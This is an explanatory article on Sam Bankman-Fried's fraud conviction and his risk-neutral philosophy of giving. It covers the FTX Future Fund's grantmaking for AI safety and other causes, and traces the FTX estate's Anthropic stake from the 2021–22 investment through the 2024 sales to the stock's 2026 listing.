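# Sam Bankman-Fried, the FTX Future Fund and AI safety funding

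## Bankman-Fried's career, his reasoning about risk and his views on AI

Sam Bankman-Fried (born 1992) is an American entrepreneur who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and is now serving 25 years in federal prison for fraud. Before FTX collapsed in November 2022, he had promised to give away almost all of a fortune in the tens of billions of dollars. Among other causes, he planned to support AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. In 2022 his foundation's grantmaking arm, the FTX Future Fund, became a large new funder of this work.

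### Career, conviction and appeals

Bankman-Fried's parents, both law professors at Stanford, had a long-standing interest in utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whichever produces the most total wellbeing. He agreed with it in theory but did little about it until he was a physics student at MIT. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the philosopher William MacAskill took him to lunch there and pitched effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and pursue the ways of doing the most good. One of MacAskill's suggestions was earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. Bankman-Fried asked The Humane League, an animal charity, whether it would rather have him or his donations, and it preferred the donations. He spent about three and a half years at the trading firm Jane Street. In 2017 he left,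 worked for a month or two as a fundraiser at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and started Alameda Research, a firm that traded on price gaps between cryptocurrency exchanges. He started FTX in 2019.

Before FTX collapsed, interviewers mostly took Bankman-Fried's giving as sincere and admirable. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen introduced him as perhaps the world's leading practitioner of earning money to give it away. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who had known Bankman-Fried for years, told listeners that he ate a vegan diet, lived with roommates and slept on a beanbag at the office. Wiblin said he did not doubt that Bankman-Fried would follow through.

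Alameda had been spending FTX customers' money. When customers rushed to withdraw it, FTX could not pay, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts in 2023. On 12 June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction, the sentence and an order to forfeit $11.02 billion. He had argued that he could have repaid customers in full, but the judges considered this irrelevant given "robust" evidence of his role in the fraud, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*.

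He petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 September, asking whether prosecutors may introduce evidence of victims' losses in a case of this kind and whether so large a forfeiture is constitutional. As of late October, the government's response was due on 16 November and the court had set no date for deciding whether to hear the case, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). Law360's *Bankman-Fried Seeks Trump Pardon On FTX Fraud Conviction* reported that he has also asked President Trump for a pardon. He maintains his innocence and describes FTX's collapse as a run on the bank.

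### The case for risk neutrality

Bankman-Fried gave his fullest account of how he thought about risk in his interview with Wiblin, recorded in February 2022. Wiblin asked why someone who wanted to do good had taken such a high-risk approach. Bankman-Fried based his answer on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

When people spend money on themselves, a second million improves their lives far less than the first. Bankman-Fried argued that the value of helping others does not fall off so quickly, because "more good is more good." Donations might eventually lose their usefulness, but only at the scale of a world with eight billion people and government budgets in the tens of trillions of dollars. Mitigating a single tropical disease can take a billion dollars a year. He concluded that donors could usefully spend at least $100 billion before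 they risked running out of good things to fund. He therefore thought a donor with less than that should be "pretty aggressive" and aim for very large wins rather than settle for making sure of some impact.

This is risk neutrality, which means choosing the option with the highest expected value, however likely a total loss is. As an example, Wiblin said that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist. Bankman-Fried completely agreed. He made a similar case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in July 2022, in *Sam Bankman-Fried*, adding that people who try to help the world would probably be over-represented among the most successful "and maybe least successful".

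He claimed to have founded FTX on this reasoning. He thought he had at least an 80% chance of building a better platform than existing ones, but he had no idea how to attract users, and he put the chance that the exchange would be "at all successful" at 20%. This made him the most optimistic person at the company. The biggest exchanges were earning a few billion dollars a year, so a 20% chance of joining them had an expected value of about $400 million a year. He lowered this to perhaps $100 million because success would not necessarily mean becoming the biggest. That was still enough for him to go ahead, although he expected to fail.

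By 2022 he no longer expected to fail. He estimated a less than 10% chance that he would end up giving away less than $1 billion, and a roughly even chance that he would give more than $50 billion. He had by then given between $50 million and $100 million, and he invited sceptics to check again in a year. FTX was bankrupt nine months later. The bankruptcy alone does not prove his estimate wrong, since unlikely outcomes sometimes happen. His remark, while giving the estimate, that he didn't "even know how to think about the tail cases" is more worrying, because a risk-neutral donor has to multiply extreme outcomes by their probabilities.

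### Double or nothing

Cowen had tested the same principle a month earlier, on 6 January 2022. Bankman-Fried had just said he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth, by creating a second one elsewhere, and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing.

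Bankman-Fried said he would, provided the two Earths were in universes that could not interact. Otherwise, he said, people from the first might have settled the second anyway, and the copy would add less than it seemed to. Cowen granted the point and asked whether repeated play would not "St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence". (The St. Petersburg paradox concerns a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected payout that hardly anyone would pay much to play.) Bankman-Fried replied that it would not necessarily do so, and might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

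Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02 (0.51 × 2) and the chance that anything is left by 0.51.

| Rounds played | Earths if every round is won | Chance of that | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.00014% | 1.49 |

After ten rounds, the expected value is about 1.22 times the original stake. About one run in 840 ends with 1,024 Earths, and the rest end with none. Each further round raises the expected value, so a risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop, even though the probability of losing everything approaches 1 as the rounds continue.

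In Cowen's version, a committed utilitarian can accept this, though not without drawbacks, because the thought experiment stipulates that each new Earth is worth as much as the first. No such stipulation applies to money, so each extra dollar may do less good than the last. Suppose the good a donor does grows as some power, below 1, of the amount donated. At 51% odds, doubling is worth the risk only if twice the money does at least 1.96 times as much good, which requires an exponent above about 0.97. The bet is therefore not worth taking unless returns diminish only very slightly. If good grows with the square root of money, one round reduces the expected good to 72% of what the donor could have done without betting. If it grows with the logarithm, a common assumption in economics, the donor should stake 2% of the fortune per round.

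There are good reasons to think that extra philanthropic money does less good as the total grows, and Bankman-Fried gave some of them himself. Donors who choose well fund the best projects first, so later money goes to weaker ones. He told Wiblin that the biggest problem he foresaw for his philanthropy was finding people to carry out the projects he wanted to fund. If there is a shortage of such people, a second $10 billion achieves less than the first. He was confident that donors could usefully spend a few billion dollars a year, but said he would be a little surprised if they could usefully spend $10 billion a year.

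Losing everything also does damage that a simple curve leaves out. In the same conversation, Wiblin said of the MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from nuclear security that organisations and careers that depend on a funder can decay quickly when the money stops, and may not be there for the next funder to support. Bankman-Fried thought this "absolutely right".

None of this makes his earlier gambles foolish. When he started Alameda, he had little to lose by the movement's standards, and the possible gain was many times the stake. Such bets can be worth taking even if the returns to giving diminish substantially. But he stated the argument for risk neutrality most confidently when he was richest, although it weakens as a donor's wealth grows.

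His wealth relative to other donors' also matters because the usefulness of one donor's next million depends on how much the others funding the same things have left. When Patel asked whether correlation between philanthropic bets was good or bad, Bankman-Fried answered that "expected value is expected value". He imagined two drugs, each with an even chance of saving one person, one in Bangladesh and the other in Mexico. Neither patient cares whether the two drugs succeed or fail together. His reasoning holds for the drugs, because saving two lives is worth twice as much as saving one, but it does not hold for fortunes that pay for the same things.

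If a hundred donors each hold one unit of money and each play one round of double or nothing at 51%, with independent coins, their total will usually land between 80 and 120 units, and the cause as a whole has taken little risk. If a single coin decides for all of them, there is a 49% chance that the cause is left with no money. A small donor whose results are independent of other donors' can therefore come close to risk neutrality, but a donor who supplies a large share of the total cannot, and neither can a group whose fortunes depend on the same market. One of Wiblin's listeners had suggested that Bankman-Fried's wealth was conceivably a third of everything that effective altruist donors had committed.

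Wiblin had qualified the argument by saying that returns do not decline much "on the scale of the amount of money that any one person can make". That is true for nearly everyone, but it was doubtful for Bankman-Fried. On 17 November 2022, six days after the bankruptcy filing, 80,000 Hours added a note to the top of the interview transcript. The interview had presented Bankman-Fried as a positive example of someone ambitiously pursuing a high-impact career. The organisation wrote that, "to say the least", it no longer endorsed that, but it did not withdraw the reasoning about risk.

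### What he said about AI

Most of Bankman-Fried's giving was based on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists focus particularly on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, and many consider advanced AI the largest such risk. Bankman-Fried took the risk from AI seriously, but he said little about it in public, and most of what he said was general. About nine minutes of the roughly three-hour 80,000 Hours interview were about AI.

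In January 2022, Cowen asked Bankman-Fried where he would give his next million dollars. Bankman-Fried chose pandemic preparedness and named Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group in which his brother was heavily involved. A month later he told Wiblin that pandemic work had probably received more of his money so far than anything else.

Pandemics stood out to Bankman-Fried because he could see what to buy, not because he ranked them as the greatest danger. He named the relative risk from biology, AI and nuclear weapons as one of his main uncertainties, large enough to change the right allocation by a factor of three to five. Detection centres, faster vaccine development and bunkers quickly added up to about $10 billion of identifiable projects, and politics and policy could absorb perhaps $1 billion every two years. He described AI as "more of a thinking thing than a money thing", but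 said there might be "a gigantic money pit at the end for AI safety" if safety came to depend on who could buy the most servers at a critical moment.

Bankman-Fried told Wiblin it had taken him a year or two to get comfortable with AI as potentially the most important cause. Since then he had doubted many of the specific approaches to it, but he treated that as a separate judgement from how important AI was. He said a person could reject every approach anyone had tried and still think AI would be the most important thing in the world if someone found a good one, and that this was close to his own position. He does not explicitly say in the transcript that effective altruists gave AI too much weight, and he used AI as an example of the movement being too slow. Early advocates had argued that a 1% chance of AI destroying the world this century would be enough to make it a priority. Others had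 dismissed this, but six years later it was the standard view.

Bankman-Fried was "definitely not" someone who thought direct work on AI risk was the only thing that mattered. He placed himself towards the broad end of the movement, among those who want to improve institutions and public debate as well as tackle a short list of threats. He reasoned that if the future depends on some crucial moment in AI development, then it matters what the decision-makers believe and value, which is shaped by the political and intellectual climate they live in. He thought AI researchers would be asking different questions if Hitler had won the Second World War. The argument is plausible but hard to act on, because nearly any improvement in public life could arguably count as AI safety work, and he offered no way to compare such improvements.

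Bankman-Fried told Wiblin that AI was "super important" but admitted that he was not confident about what to do. He disliked what he took to be the consensus in EA, that AI would be either safe or unsafe and the job was to make it safe. He expected a range of outcomes from amazing to catastrophic. His most definite concern was that "nonaligned AI labs" might build very powerful systems before others did. Their design choices might then become permanent, possibly within days if the systems could improve themselves. Alameda's $500 million investment in the AI company Anthropic that year would fit this concern, though he did not mention any such investment in that discussion.

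Bankman-Fried distrusted confident forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive. He thought the odds were extremely low for the next year and moderately low "but not implausible" for the next five, and said it "absolutely could" arrive within 25. He would have been sceptical of anyone who put the chance of its ever arriving above 80%. Because it might come soon, he thought donors had reason to spend at least a few per cent of their money each year. In a real crisis, he said, he would be willing to spend $10 billion on AI safety in three years, or in a few weeks if that made sense.

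Wiblin worried that powerful AI would spread to more and more people, some of them hostile, and said he did not know how to deal with that. Bankman-Fried asked what the "end game" was, because even if there were a plan to keep one system stable, someone else could develop a rogue one ten years later. They discussed a standoff between AI systems, similar to nuclear deterrence. Bankman-Fried thought it might work with luck but said he "wouldn't bet on it", and neither of them had a better proposal.

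In the July 2022 interview, Patel asked about causes that might work against each other, such as economic growth and the speed of AI development. Bankman-Fried answered that if what matters is how fast safety research advances relative to research on making AI more capable, many interventions have a "confusing impact on safety as a whole" because they advance both. This is a difficulty for anyone funding the field, since money that trains researchers or buys computing power can serve either purpose. He did not say how a funder should deal with it. Elsewhere in the interview he complained that EA sometimes became "too narrow-minded and specific" in plotting how an action would lead to good results, and said he had come to favour work that would still be useful if the prevailing picture of the future was wrong.

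Patel also asked Bankman-Fried whether to think of his philanthropy as a billion dollars a year or as a $30 billion reserve in case an existential risk suddenly required a lot of cash. Bankman-Fried wasn't sure, and said he and his colleagues were discussing it.

Dellinger (2026) reported on 20 November, in *Sam Bankman-Fried Says AI Has 25% Chance of Ending Humanity*, that Bankman-Fried had put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 25%. He gave the figure from prison, in an interview with Eli Goldfine, a 14-year-old podcaster and forecaster. When he discussed AI with Wiblin in 2022, he gave odds on when it would arrive but not on whether it would end in catastrophe, so the two interviews don't show whether he has become more worried.

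## How the Future Fund gave out money and what it paid for

By 2021 many people in effective altruism shared Bankman-Fried's worry that he would run short of people to fund before he ran short of money. Donors had committed more money to the movement's causes than anyone knew how to spend well, a problem they called the funding overhang. The Future Fund started work in February 2022 and spent its first months testing ways to give money away faster.

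### The funding overhang

In *Is effective altruism growing?* (80,000 Hours, July 2021), Benjamin Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism. He attributed $22.5 billion of this to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who gives through the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and $16.5 billion to Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX. Donors were giving away about $420 million a year, around 1% of the total.

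Todd illustrated the overhang with what he called "semi-made-up numbers". If the movement has 7,500 members and donors employ 30% of them at $100,000 a year each, the annual cost is $225 million. A stock of $50 billion yielding 2% brings in $1 billion a year, which leaves $775 million. The same calculation for 2015, with $10 billion and 2,500 people, leaves $125 million.

More than a third of Todd's total was the paper value of FTX and related holdings. He warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a crash, and that its founders couldn't sell much of their stake without driving down the price. Without the FTX money, Todd's method still leaves an overhang of about $370 million a year.

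The argument is weaker on what counts as a good project. Todd accepted that donors could also pay people outside the movement, such as academics. *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (MacAskill, May 2022) pointed out that donors could easily spend everything they had on cash transfers to poor people, or on computing power for the most safety-conscious AI labs. Donors were short of projects they thought clearly better than these, especially in fields such as AI risk, where few organisations could use large sums productively.

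MacAskill still thought giving should rise a great deal. At a 5% return, donors would have to spend about $2 billion a year to stop their capital from growing. He guessed that the Future Fund might give $300 million in 2022, which was $1.2 billion less than the yearly return on the fortunes of Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang, another FTX founder. He therefore argued that a project that could absorb a lot of money was worth more than before, even if each dollar achieved less, and that it often made more sense to try something than to study it at length. He also warned that people might come to believe whatever would get them funded, mediocre projects might keep going, and visible extravagance might drive away morally serious people, but he thought too little ambition might be the more likely mistake.

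### The launch and the project ideas

Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, ran the Future Fund. The rest of the team at launch was Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill. The fund announced that it planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and could in principle manage $1 billion. It had no specialist staff for particular causes. A reader asked what it would add to Open Philanthropy, which already had more money than projects to spend it on in some of the same areas. The fund replied that its outlook was very similar, but it hoped its new methods would start projects that would not otherwise happen.

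The Future Fund published a long list of projects it wanted someone to start, and favoured those that could eventually make good use of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It also ran a one-week competition for additions to the list, offering $5,000 for each idea it accepted, and received close to 1,000 entries (Future Fund, 2022). Three of the six winners concerned AI. One proposed a company that would supply AI safety researchers with carefully produced human judgements, for instance on whether a critique of an argument was good. This data is slow to collect, and some research teams were managing their own contractors to get it.

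In *Awards for the Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition*, Beckstead (2022) wrote that he and his colleagues already knew most of the ideas they liked, and that none was exceptional enough to earn more than the standard prize. The fund knew of many projects worth doing but lacked people to do them.

### Regranting, the open call and staff grants

By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) breaks them down by channel. The rounded figures do not add up exactly.

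| Channel | Grants | Total | Average grant | AI grants | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | $0.2M | 60 | $11M |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | $0.4M | 15 | $5M |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | $2.9M | 1 | $5M |
| All | 262 | $132M | $0.5M | 76 | $20M |

Regranting means giving outside individuals their own budgets from which to recommend grants. The Future Fund tried this with 21 people at first, and by early April it had more than 100. Budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with most near the lower end. Regrantors recommended promising people or projects, and the fund's staff checked each recommendation mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. Unless the staff found a problem, they normally approved the grant, usually within 72 hours, and the fund paid the grantee. A second group of more than 50 people could recommend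 grants but had no budgets. The fund partly randomised who joined each group to compare them.

One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and wrote to him. The fund approved a grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm and work on biosecurity policy.

Regrantors earned more for making more and better grants, and part of their pay depended on whether the fund later backed the same projects itself. This gave them a reason to be careful, but also to choose projects the staff would like, even though the fund wanted regrantors partly to find projects its staff would overlook.

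The fund kept the regrantors' names private. Several readers of the June update defended this, arguing that a public list would let applicants look for the most credulous regrantor and might make regrantors suspect every new acquaintance of wanting money. But someone who knew no regrantors had little way of reaching one, though they could apply directly to the fund while its open call was running.

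More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June. The regrantors as a group had used $31 million of the more than $100 million set aside for them, and 11 large grants accounted for $23 million of that. Even so, the staff were more excited about regranting than about anything else they had tried. They would not otherwise have known about most of the grants, and regranting took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the open call. They thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without giving the regrantor's judgement much extra weight. If so, deferring to regrantors changed the decision on only about $6 million, and the regrantors' main contribution was finding the grantees.

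The open call ran for three weeks from 28 February. The fund received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69, or 4%. Initial reviewers scored each application out of ten. About a fifth scored six or more, and the fund accepted 18% of these, which made up most of the 69. Staff decided on the large majority of applications within about two weeks, but spent much of that time arguing over borderline cases.

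Beckstead and colleagues judged that the call had gone "somewhat worse than expected". They had hoped to attract technology founders from outside the movement, but the applications that interested them came mostly from people already in it or working in the fund's areas. They had asked for projects that could grow, but some applicants requested tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at the outset. One reader objected that three weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to hear of the fund and form a serious plan. That objection seems right, so the result is weak evidence about whether such founders exist.

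The staff also made 25 grants and investments that they had found themselves. The largest were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker, about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and $10 million to HelixNano, a company developing a Covid-19 vaccine meant to work against all variants. Beckstead and his colleagues had expected these grants to be good but hard to scale up, and thought other funders would have paid for most of the best ones anyway. They saw no reason to change their minds. Yet what the fund considered ordinary grantmaking made up 55% of its spending in the first four months, more than its two main experiments combined.

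All these assessments came from the people who had designed the programmes, when few grantees could have finished anything. The designers could judge how much staff time a grant took and whether it still looked sensible, but not what it had achieved. Parker Whitfill, one of the readers, suggested that the fund later compare applicants who had just passed its cut-off with those who had just missed it, or approve some grants at random. The fund planned to review regranting systematically after the trial ended in the autumn, but FTX failed in November.

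### What the money did for AI safety

AI received more grants than any other area, 76 of the 262, but only about $20 million of the $132 million. Work on biological risks and recovery from catastrophes received $30 million in 30 grants, and effective altruism received $34 million. This fits Bankman-Fried's view that AI needed thought more than money. A vaccine trial costs millions, while a few months of a young researcher's time costs tens of thousands. All but one of the AI grants came through regrantors and the open call, though the one led by staff made up a quarter of the AI funding.

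Some grants in other categories also supported AI safety indirectly. The $34 million for effective altruism paid for conferences and student groups, which lead some people to work on AI. The staff also gave $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers publish and argue.

The largest AI grant made through a regrantor was $5 million to Ought, a research organisation that was building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. Ought's work was relevant to safety because it concerned how people might supervise AI systems that do work too complex for them to check. If a system breaks a task into steps that a person can inspect, that person can reward sound steps rather than any final answer that looks right. The grant also paid for a useful product, so it may have advanced AI capabilities as well as safety.

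The open call led to a $1.5 million grant to Cornell University for the mathematician Lionel Levine, his students and collaborators to work on the theory of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Beckstead and colleagues singled out the work as a notable AI project they might not otherwise have considered.

Other grants paid to bring people into AI safety. The ML Safety Scholars Program received up to $490,000 to teach as many as 100 students machine learning and safety for nine weeks over a summer, or about $4,900 a student if every place was filled. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research and study, primarily in AI safety. These grants directly address a shortage of people, but they take years to produce results, and the money has to last until the students can find jobs.

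A few grants supported contests for established researchers. For example, the fund gave $50,000 in prizes for detecting "trojans", hidden flaws that make a neural network suddenly change its behaviour under conditions its users don't know about.

AI Impacts, a research group, received up to $250,000 to repeat its 2016 survey asking AI researchers when machines would outperform people. The fund was also interested in improving forecasting more generally. Regrantors directed $2 million to the new Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, which would pay forecasters to make estimates and explain their reasoning. They also chose a $1 million investment in Manifold Markets, where users bet play money on future events, and $200,000 for Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with uncertain quantities. A donor choosing between AI, pandemics and nuclear war needs probabilities that nobody can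 look up, so tools for estimating them are appealing. But it is much less certain that people can forecast events decades away, and play-money markets on shorter-term questions don't settle that.

The fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to Fortune (2022). This was well above its own minimum for the year but far below the $1 billion it had said it might award.

### The AI Worldview Prize

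On 23 September 2022 the fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that their interest in AI rested on difficult judgements that too few outsiders had examined. They thought it quite possible that AI was "a misguided sideshow", that it deserved even more of their money, or that they were working on the wrong parts of it, and their conclusion could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

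The contest concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the fund defined as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or any AI that transformed the world as deeply. Beckstead gave his probabilities for three propositions, and entrants had until 23 December to publish arguments that would change those probabilities.

| Proposition | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
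|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

These were betting odds rather than the output of a tested model. Beckstead thought AGI was about twice as likely to arrive in a given year now as in a year at the end of the century, with the odds sloping down in between. If the yearly chance falls in a straight line, his forecast implies a roughly 41% chance of AGI by 2070. Multiplying that by 15% gives about a 6% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and is followed by the kind of catastrophe he had in mind.

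Entrants could also win $200,000 for writing the new standard reference on one of the questions, or the standard critique of the fund's position. The three most informative entries would receive at least $50,000 each, and a few more would receive $15,000.

The fund would be judging attacks on its own beliefs. Beckstead and his colleagues conceded that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit to a mistake. They therefore planned a separate panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, chosen by the company Good Judgment. The panel could recommend $200,000 or more for an entry that it thought deserved one of the large prizes but had not won one. This was a real check on the fund, but the panel would read only a selection of entries, and an entrant whom the fund had wrongly refused $1.5 million might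 receive much less.

A commenter called nostalgebraist doubted that the fund was open to persuasion. Open Philanthropy had already paid outside experts to review several of the reports on which Beckstead relied, and some of the reviewers had disagreed strongly. One economist put the probability of AI causing explosive economic growth at "Like 0% low". Nostalgebraist asked what would change Beckstead's mind if those reviews had not. Tom Davidson, who wrote two of the reports, replied that he had answered each review, and that several were more favourable than the quotations suggested. Davidson's replies explained his own views, so entrants still had to guess which considerations would matter to Beckstead.

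The forecaster Nuño Sempere disliked the thresholds. Two essays might each move Beckstead halfway to a threshold, leaving the first author with nothing, and a writer who had found good arguments on both sides had a reason to publish only one side. He suggested paying for each shift in proportion to its size. Owen Cotton-Barratt answered that small shifts are worth very little to a funder. Someone who becomes one percentage point more confident in a scenario may move 1% of the budget towards it, and that money does about 1% more good. A ten-point change moves 10% of the budget, and that money does about 10% more good, so the total gain is a hundred times larger. His argument depends on a particular rate of diminishing returns, but it is a good reason to pay disproportionately for large changes, although writers would still have an incentive to present only one side.

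Others pointed out that the contest covered too little. If an entrant had accepted all of Beckstead's probabilities but shown that AI safety work was ten times less effective than the fund believed, the fund's priorities would have changed, but the entry would not have qualified for the main prizes.

FTX failed before the contest reached its deadline, and Beckstead added a note saying that the fund's staff had resigned and the prizes would very probably go unpaid. Open Philanthropy then promised its own contest, partly so that entrants' work would not go to waste. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered a total of $225,000 for six winning entries, less than half of a single $500,000 Future Fund prize. The new contest kept the questions about whether AGI would arrive by 2043 and how likely catastrophe would be if it arrived by 2070, and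 it accepted work published since the original contest opened. Open Philanthropy later chose the winners. Forecasts of AGI have mostly moved earlier since 2022, and in 2026 Beckstead's 20% estimate for AGI by 2043 looks low.

### Political spending in 2022

Bankman-Fried's political spending was separate from the Future Fund. He was the main donor to Protect Our Future, a political action committee that supported Democratic candidates for Congress and said its priority was pandemic prevention. He also backed the lobbying group Guarding Against Pandemics. The aim was to get the federal government to spend far more on preventing pandemics than private donors could, by lobbying members of Congress and helping to elect sympathetic candidates. Protect Our Future spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a first-time politician who had worked on AI governance. Flynn campaigned on pandemic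 prevention in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon, and in May 2022 he lost by a wide margin to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator.

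## What bankruptcy did to the Anthropic stake and to the grants

Most of the FTX money that went to AI was a single investment. *The New York Times* counted more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations, according to *How FTX’s Collapse Impacts AI* (December 2022). Anthropic received $500 million of that, leaving about $30 million for all the others. The $500 million bought Anthropic shares, which the bankruptcy estate (the failed companies' assets, managed by court-supervised administrators for the creditors) could sell. The grants, by contrast, were gifts. Some recipients never got theirs, and others had to worry about giving the money back.

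### The investment and its terms

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic at the start of 2021. Grigera Naón (2026), citing the *Times* in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, writes that Bankman-Fried and Dario Amodei moved in the same circles and both worried about powerful AI, and that mutual acquaintances put them in touch.

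Some reports date the investment to 2021 and others to 2022, and both dates have a basis. Clifton Bay, an FTX subsidiary, paid the $500 million in October 2021, according to a court motion described by the news site Unchained. The money became about 44.54 million preferred shares in Anthropic's Series B round the following year, according to Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), which also links the paying entity to Alameda. Anthropic announced the round on 29 April 2022. It raised $580 million and Bankman-Fried was the lead investor, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022), so FTX supplied about 86% of the total. Bankman-Fried had already paid when he talked to Wiblin about AI labs in February 2022.

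Anthropic had about 40 employees at the time. It said the round would help it build large-scale infrastructure for studying and improving the safety of models that need a lot of computing power. That infrastructure can also make models more capable, so it is hard to say how much of the $500 million to count as safety funding.

The shares came to about 13.56% of the company but carried no votes, so Bankman-Fried had funded a large part of Anthropic's early work without gaining any formal say in it. Amodei said in Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) that Bankman-Fried had seemed a good fit because he was optimistic about AI and interested in safety, but had raised enough red flags for Anthropic to keep him off the board and give him non-voting stock. His later conduct "turned out to be much, much, much more extreme and bad" than Amodei had imagined. Amodei gave this account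 after Bankman-Fried's conviction, when he had reason to say he had been suspicious. The non-voting terms are better supported, since a press report quoted in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* also describes Series B stock as non-voting.

### The sale in 2024

Anthropic raised money several times after the Series B by issuing new shares to other investors. This diluted the FTX stake, which had shrunk to 7.84% of the company by January 2024 even though the number of shares in it had not changed.

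In February 2024 the FTX estate asked the bankruptcy court for permission to sell its Anthropic stake. Unchained reported that the estate wanted to take advantage of investors' enthusiasm for AI and avoid further dilution. The judge gave permission, according to Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules*.

In the first sale, 24 buyers agreed to pay $884 million for 29.5 million shares. The largest buyer, ATIC Third International Investment, a company tied to the Abu Dhabi government, paid $500 million for 16.6 million shares. Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's former employer, paid $100 million for 3.3 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reported that funds managed by Fidelity took nearly 1.5 million more. Anthropic's founders had told the bankers not to sell to Saudi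 Arabia, on national security grounds, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake*. About two months after the first sale, the estate sold the remaining shares for $452 million, bringing the total to about $1.34 billion.

The estate seems to have got roughly the market price for its Anthropic shares, though Grigera Naón calls these fire-sale prices. Both sales worked out at about $30 a share. If 7.84% of Anthropic sold for $1.34 billion, the buyers were valuing the whole company at about $17 billion, and press reports of its valuation at the time ranged from $15 billion to $18.4 billion.

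### What the shares were worth in November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at $97.17. Basis Desk valued the former FTX holding at $43.28 billion, about 32 times what the estate had received for it.

That figure depends on a ten-for-one stock split, since 44.54 million shares at $97.17 each would be worth only $4.3 billion. Anthropic's total share count is consistent with such a split. Before the listing, a price of $78 a share valued the company at roughly $1.4 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares, while the 7.84% figure implies about 570 million in January 2024. Without a split, the count would have grown more than thirtyfold in under three years. A ten-for-one split reduces that growth to roughly a tripling, which is believable for a company that kept raising money and paying staff in stock.

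The table restates everything in post-split shares.

| | FTX's shares | Part of the company | Price per share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, 2021–22 | 445 million | 13.56% | $1.12 | $0.5 billion |
| Estate's sales, 2024 | 445 million | 7.84% | $3.00 | $1.34 billion |
| First day's close, 2026 | 445 million | about 2.5% | $97.17 | $43.3 billion |

Some published estimates are far higher. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) multiplied a hypothetical valuation of $1.5 trillion by 7.84%, while noting that this left out later dilution. Dilution would reduce the stake to 2.5%, worth about $37 billion at the same valuation, so the published figure is about three times too big. An estimate of $75 billion is too high for the same reason. At the first day's closing price, a stake worth that much would be about 770 million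 shares, and FTX had 445 million.

### Who should have had the gain

Bankman-Fried criticised the administrators over the sale in an interview that the *Times* published on 16 November 2026, three days before the shares began trading. He had already called handing FTX over to John Ray, who ran the companies in bankruptcy, his biggest mistake (Cryptonews, *Sam Bankman-Fried Says Handing FTX to CEO John Ray Was ‘Biggest Mistake’*).

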